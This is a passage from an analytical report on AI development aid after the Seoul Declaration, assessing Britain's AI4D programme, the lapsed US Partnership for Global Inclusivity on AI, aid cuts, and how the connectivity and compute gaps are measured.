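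Hardware may also sit unused. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned at the Maitri session that data centres could become "white elephants" in countries that lack data in their own languages. When Gitau worked for the African Development Bank, staff would return to a project three years after buying computers and find that nobody had ever switched them on. She advised governments to prepare talent, data and uses first. Her advice applies equally to data centres bought with American loans and those in public programmes.

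Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, objected to diffusion itself. He said technology executives at the summit had made it their buzzword, and it reminded him of trickle-down economics, the theory that everyone eventually gains if the rich get richer. Singh and colleagues put the AI investments announced around the summit at more than $200 billion. Dhar said that when he asked who would benefit from new data centres, the conversation sometimes fell flat. He wanted institutions that would actively bring compute, data and political influence to communities with a problem to solve.

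The Takshashila Institution takes a more favourable view, arguing that the lasting economic gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread. The think tank and Dhar can both be right, because it describes where the gains come from and he was asking who receives them. The evidence supports Dhar on one point, which is that making a product available has not been enough to spread its use evenly. Much of the world can already use ChatGPT for free, yet internet users in rich countries visit it far more often than those in poor ones.

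Kratsios based his case for the American approach on local ownership. He said US companies can build independent infrastructure abroad: "They build it; it's yours." Buyers could keep sensitive data under their own control and adapt open models to local languages. Ownership would address part of Dhar's concern, since a government that owns the machines can reserve time on them for hospitals or universities. But buyers would still depend on Washington. Kratsios recalled that the previous administration's export rules had put India in a "supposed second tier" until President Trump repealed them. A future president could restore such rules, and a data centre that cannot get new American chips will gradually fall behind.

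McKey, a fellow at Harvard's Ash Center, writes that the rhetoric of sovereignty in New Delhi "masked a reality of dependence". Brookings agrees with Kratsios that most countries cannot build every layer of AI themselves, but recommends that they work out where they depend on others and buy from several suppliers. That is sounder advice than relying on one country, but it is hard to put into practice for the most advanced systems because the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune.

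### A say in the rules

The Seoul leaders had promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in talks on AI governance. The New Delhi summit is the best evidence so far that developing countries have gained a larger role. India set the agenda, and Kenya and Egypt helped lead the working group on AI resources, which brought together more than 30 countries. According to Singh and Garg, the group began with consultations rather than the positions of the leading AI powers. Garg told the Maitri session that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it.

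The results were more modest. The group's members got a separate heading for their subject in the declaration, but the endorsers only took note of their Charter. India also deserves much of the credit for the wider participation. The Seoul signatories took part and endorsed the outcome, which is roughly what they had promised.

Participation by governments is also a narrow kind of inclusion. McKey points out that the declaration addresses access across countries, which Cuba and Iran could endorse as easily as democracies could, but not who controls AI within each country. The Seoul leaders had at least mentioned divides within countries.

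The United States has turned against the UN's work on the subject. In Seoul it had joined the other leaders in welcoming negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The Compact led to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which developing countries could attend without an invitation from a summit host. Its first meeting was planned for July 2026. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that forums like the Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" and that AI governance "must be local". A country can govern AI within its borders, but it would have no say over the companies and export rules that determine what AI it can get.

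Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Brookings.

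## What the signatories paid for and delivered

The Seoul signatories did not say how to judge their pledge to help bridge AI and digital divides. A fair test is whether a programme began after the summit, governments have paid out money for it, and someone has measured a result. AI for Development (AI4D), which Britain and Canada fund, has the best public record of spending and results, but it started five weeks before the leaders signed. The main American programme began after Seoul and appears to have stopped within months.

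No official body tracks the pledge. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) says the summits still rely on "informal governance structures, host-driven agendas, and an ad hoc secretariat". This probably explains the lack of tracking, since there is no permanent staff to ask governments for reports and each host can move on to a new theme. The evidence therefore has to come from governments' own records, and some governments publish far more than others.

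### AI4D's first year

AI4D pays for university labs, policy research, datasets and new AI tools, mainly in Africa. Its current phase has a budget of £63.6 million over five years, according to *AI for Development* (2025), the first annual review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Britain is contributing £53 million and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) the rest. The phase began on 15 April 2024 and builds on a programme that IDRC and Sweden's aid agency launched in 2020.

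Seoul therefore did not create AI4D, though the leaders did call for more cooperation and the programme has grown since. In October 2025 Britain announced £1 million for evaluations of AI tools and a new AI4D lab in Cape Town. An Asian policy network followed in February 2026, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*. Seoul probably did not prompt the October projects, since the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* presents them as a response to a G20 initiative.

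By April 2025, one year into the five-year programme, FCDO had paid out £6,455,678, or 12% of the £53 million it had promised. A slow start is normal for a programme of this kind. Staff spent much of the year designing projects and took on 34, including 15 from the earlier phase.

The most visible achievement is a network of 12 AI labs at public universities in 11 African countries. FCDO's count includes two labs, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, that it elsewhere describes as "soon to be established", and two more, in Burkina Faso and Mali, that IDRC alone pays for. That left eight working labs with British funding. FCDO had already counted 12 labs in April, but six months later the British government announced the Cape Town lab as the 12th.

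FCDO gave the programme an A+, meaning it moderately exceeded expectations. AI4D's own lead and manager at FCDO carried out the review, and a colleague from the same team checked it. Most of the targets are counts of activities. Grantees produced 19 working and conference papers (the target was 10) and six datasets (the target was three), and they involved policymakers in research 66 times (the target was 20). These margins suggest that the targets were too easy, and the reviewers themselves recommend more realistic ones for research papers.

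The most useful result so far may be in policy. Researchers with AI4D grants contributed to national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and to the African Union's continental strategy. Some were only consulted, but a country needs this kind of expertise to govern AI for itself. The labs have also begun to produce local data, such as recordings of English accents from different parts of Ghana.

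The programme reported reaching 1,100 people, exactly its target. They had used tools from the earlier phase, mostly chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, whereas the money went mainly on research grants. Dividing the money by the number of people, which gives almost £5,900 each, is therefore misleading. FCDO did not expect new tools to reach the public on a large scale in the first year, but AI4D could not yet show that any tool from its current phase had benefited the public.

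A second review would help show whether that has changed, but FCDO does not seem to have published one by September 2026. *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) still cites the A+ as the most recent published review score. FCDO also plans to measure AI4D's influence on policy by counting the countries that improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition was due in mid-2026. Comparing the two editions is a real before-and-after test, but not an entirely independent one, because FCDO lists the release of the first edition among AI4D's achievements.

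### Britain's shrinking aid budget

AI4D has continued while Britain's aid budget has shrunk. In February 2025 the British government decided to cut aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), by the official aid watchdog ICAI, puts the fall at 42%, from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027-28.

Kenya, Tanzania and Rwanda all have AI4D labs, and by 2028-29 each country will receive only £5 million a year in country aid. AI4D has its own budget, so the labs will not necessarily lose money. But FCDO's country offices can add to that budget, as the Ghana office has done, and several will have much less to add.

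FCDO's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026) lists the government's main aid priorities as humanitarian work, global health, and climate and nature, "underpinned by economic development". Digital development is not among them. Vota found only one digital budget line in the accompanying tables, which gives a directorate called Global Tech £70 million over three years. The £24 million for 2026/27 is about 0.35% of FCDO's programme aid that year and equals roughly a penny for each of the 2 billion people who are offline.

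The £70 million may not be the whole digital budget. Vota could not establish whether it includes AI4D, which would take up about half of it. AI4D may instead belong to FCDO's research portfolio, which is worth up to £1 billion by 2030, according to FCDO's *Global Research and Technology Development Approach Paper* (2026). This seems plausible because the portfolio's priorities include inclusive AI, "closing digital divides" and computing infrastructure. The portfolio includes a newer programme that builds on AI4D and will use AI to predict weather, engineer crops and discover drugs, according to FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*.

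If AI4D is in the research portfolio, Britain is spending more on the divides than the Global Tech line suggests. FCDO could settle this by publishing a breakdown. Bond, a network of British aid organisations, complains in *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) that detailed information about the cuts has been scarce and slow to appear.

Britain's strongest result on the digital divide came before Seoul. Its Digital Access Programme had reached 10.2 million people and helped five countries cut their digital gaps by more than 26%, according to a government strategy from March 2024 that Vota cites. In the same strategy, Britain promised to help at least 20 countries halve their connectivity gaps by 2030, a much firmer commitment than any it signed in Seoul two months later. The strategy remains in force and the programme officially runs until March 2030. But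 when Vota searched in August 2026 for the new phase ministers had promised, he found no launch, procurement notice or budget.

### The American partnership

The United States launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in September 2024, four months after Seoul. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined it. A US State Department leaflet, *Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI*, gives the total as more than $100 million for computing, training and local datasets in developing countries. As announced, the partnership matched the Seoul pledge well, and it included the computing power that António Guterres had asked for and the leaders had left out.

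The $100 million included both cash and free training, which NVIDIA offered and valued at about $10 million. The US government's share was $33 million, of which $10 million was for expanding access and the other $23 million depended on work with Congress.

The Partnership had little time to spend the money. Turkey's higher education council, YÖK (2025), advertised the $10 million call for projects on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, with expressions of interest due on 31 January. In *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, Okolo (2026) writes that the Partnership was "inoperational" a year later, though she also calls its status unclear. By then the administration had shut down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which was to provide part of the money. The companies may have delivered some of their training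 and computing credits anyway. The call for projects is the last available record of the government's $33 million.

The US State Department has since offered a smaller programme with a more commercial purpose. *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026) invited bids for $4 million to help other countries write AI strategies, remove regulatory barriers and train officials. It aims to turn those countries into future buyers of American AI, partly through the American AI Exports Program. Only US organisations could apply, and bids closed on 11 May 2026.

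The training can still be useful despite the commercial motives, because an official in Fiji who learns to run an AI system gains a skill regardless of who sold the software. The department wants the contractor to report how many trainees show improved knowledge, which would be better evidence than most of AI4D's first-year targets. But $4 million is about an eighth of the government's earlier $33 million, and the contractor must also report the value of any deals the programme supports.

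Other recent American funding, offered through the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) in awards of up to $50 million, is meant to secure AI supply chains instead. Floridian Press' *State Department Launches Edge AI Package Developments* reports on a related plan that is closer to the digital divide: the department wants to speed up the supply of affordable smartphones in the Indo-Pacific, provided they run Android or iOS.

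The largest American contribution to narrowing the compute gap may be the $90 million that the government's development finance agency invested in Cassava Technologies in December 2024, after the Seoul Declaration. Cassava is the African company that is installing 2,000 AI chips, and it can supply computing power within Africa. According to Okolo, the government also has $300 million invested in Cassava's data-centre subsidiary. It is unclear how much of the $90 million paid for AI chips. Cassava's investors will presumably want a return, so local researchers may still struggle to afford the machines.

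### The other signatories

Canada, the EU, France and Germany also have programmes that are relevant to the pledge. The EU's is the largest, but it covers research partnerships between Africa and Europe in general, and the share for AI could be small.

| Signatory | Programme | Budget | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI4D, through IDRC | About £10.6 million | Active; expanded into Asia in 2026 |
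| EU | Africa Initiative, part of the Horizon Europe research programme | €500.5 million for research of all kinds | Money allocated across 24 calls for proposals, according to Okolo |
| France | Current AI | €100 million | First grants in June 2026 |
| Germany | AI work by GIZ, its development agency | No figure available | Multiyear commitments, according to Okolo |
| Australia, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Not researched | – | – |

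Adding up these budgets would not give a reliable total, partly because donors often support the same projects. The French embassy in Ghana, for example, gave €1.03 million to the AI4D lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. FCDO cites the grant as evidence that AI4D offers good value for money, so anyone comparing the signatories' records could easily count it twice.

### The fall in aid

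Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to preliminary OECD figures. American aid fell by 56.9%. The five largest donors (Germany, the United States, Britain, Japan and France) all signed the Seoul Declaration, and together they account for 95.7% of the decline.

The United States accounts for most of the fall. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, attributes 93% of the fall to the five together and 70% to the United States alone. The poorest regions lost more than the average. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025, and the OECD expects another 11.6% drop in 2026.

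Total aid figures are weak evidence about the Seoul pledge because they include food, medicine and the cost of supporting refugees in donor countries, and do not show how much went to AI. A government could cut its aid budget and protect its AI programmes, as Britain seems to have done so far with AI4D. The figures are better evidence about the conditions in which poor countries are trying to catch up, since a lab needs electricity and graduates as well as a research grant.

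The cuts may also have affected AI projects directly. AI4D had secured co-funding from USAID and the Gates Foundation for a new computing initiative before the administration broke up USAID. By April 2025, FCDO was describing USAID as a former participant in the group of donors that coordinates AI funding.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

The available figures show wide gaps in connectivity, compute and AI use, but they do not reliably show what has changed since May 2024. ITU's 2026 estimates imply a gap of 61 percentage points in internet use between high-income and low-income countries. ITU relies on estimates because many poor countries rarely survey internet use, and it can revise its figures when it receives better data. A difference of a few points between two editions therefore does not necessarily mean that more people have come online.

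Compute is harder to track over time. The World Bank's figures on data-centre capacity include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI. The OECD's 2023 pilot found public-cloud AI compute in 17 countries and the Oxford census found it in 33, but the two counts are not comparable because the pilot covered only OECD members and the census covered the whole world.

Mahler and colleagues measure AI use by ChatGPT visits per internet user, so the AI gap can appear to widen as the connectivity gap narrows. If millions of people in poor countries get online for the first time and few of them try ChatGPT, visits per internet user will fall in those countries.

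Even a clear trend would not show whether the pledge had worked, because nobody knows what the signatories would have spent without it. The AI programmes with published budgets are also tiny relative to the 2 billion people offline, and phone companies' prices, household incomes and electricity supply are likely to have much more influence on who gets online. A widening gap would not prove that the programmes had failed either, because AI use could grow quickly in poor countries and still grow faster in rich ones.

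Some of the progress may also come from countries that did not sign. Okolo reports that African researchers are increasingly using models such as China's DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones.
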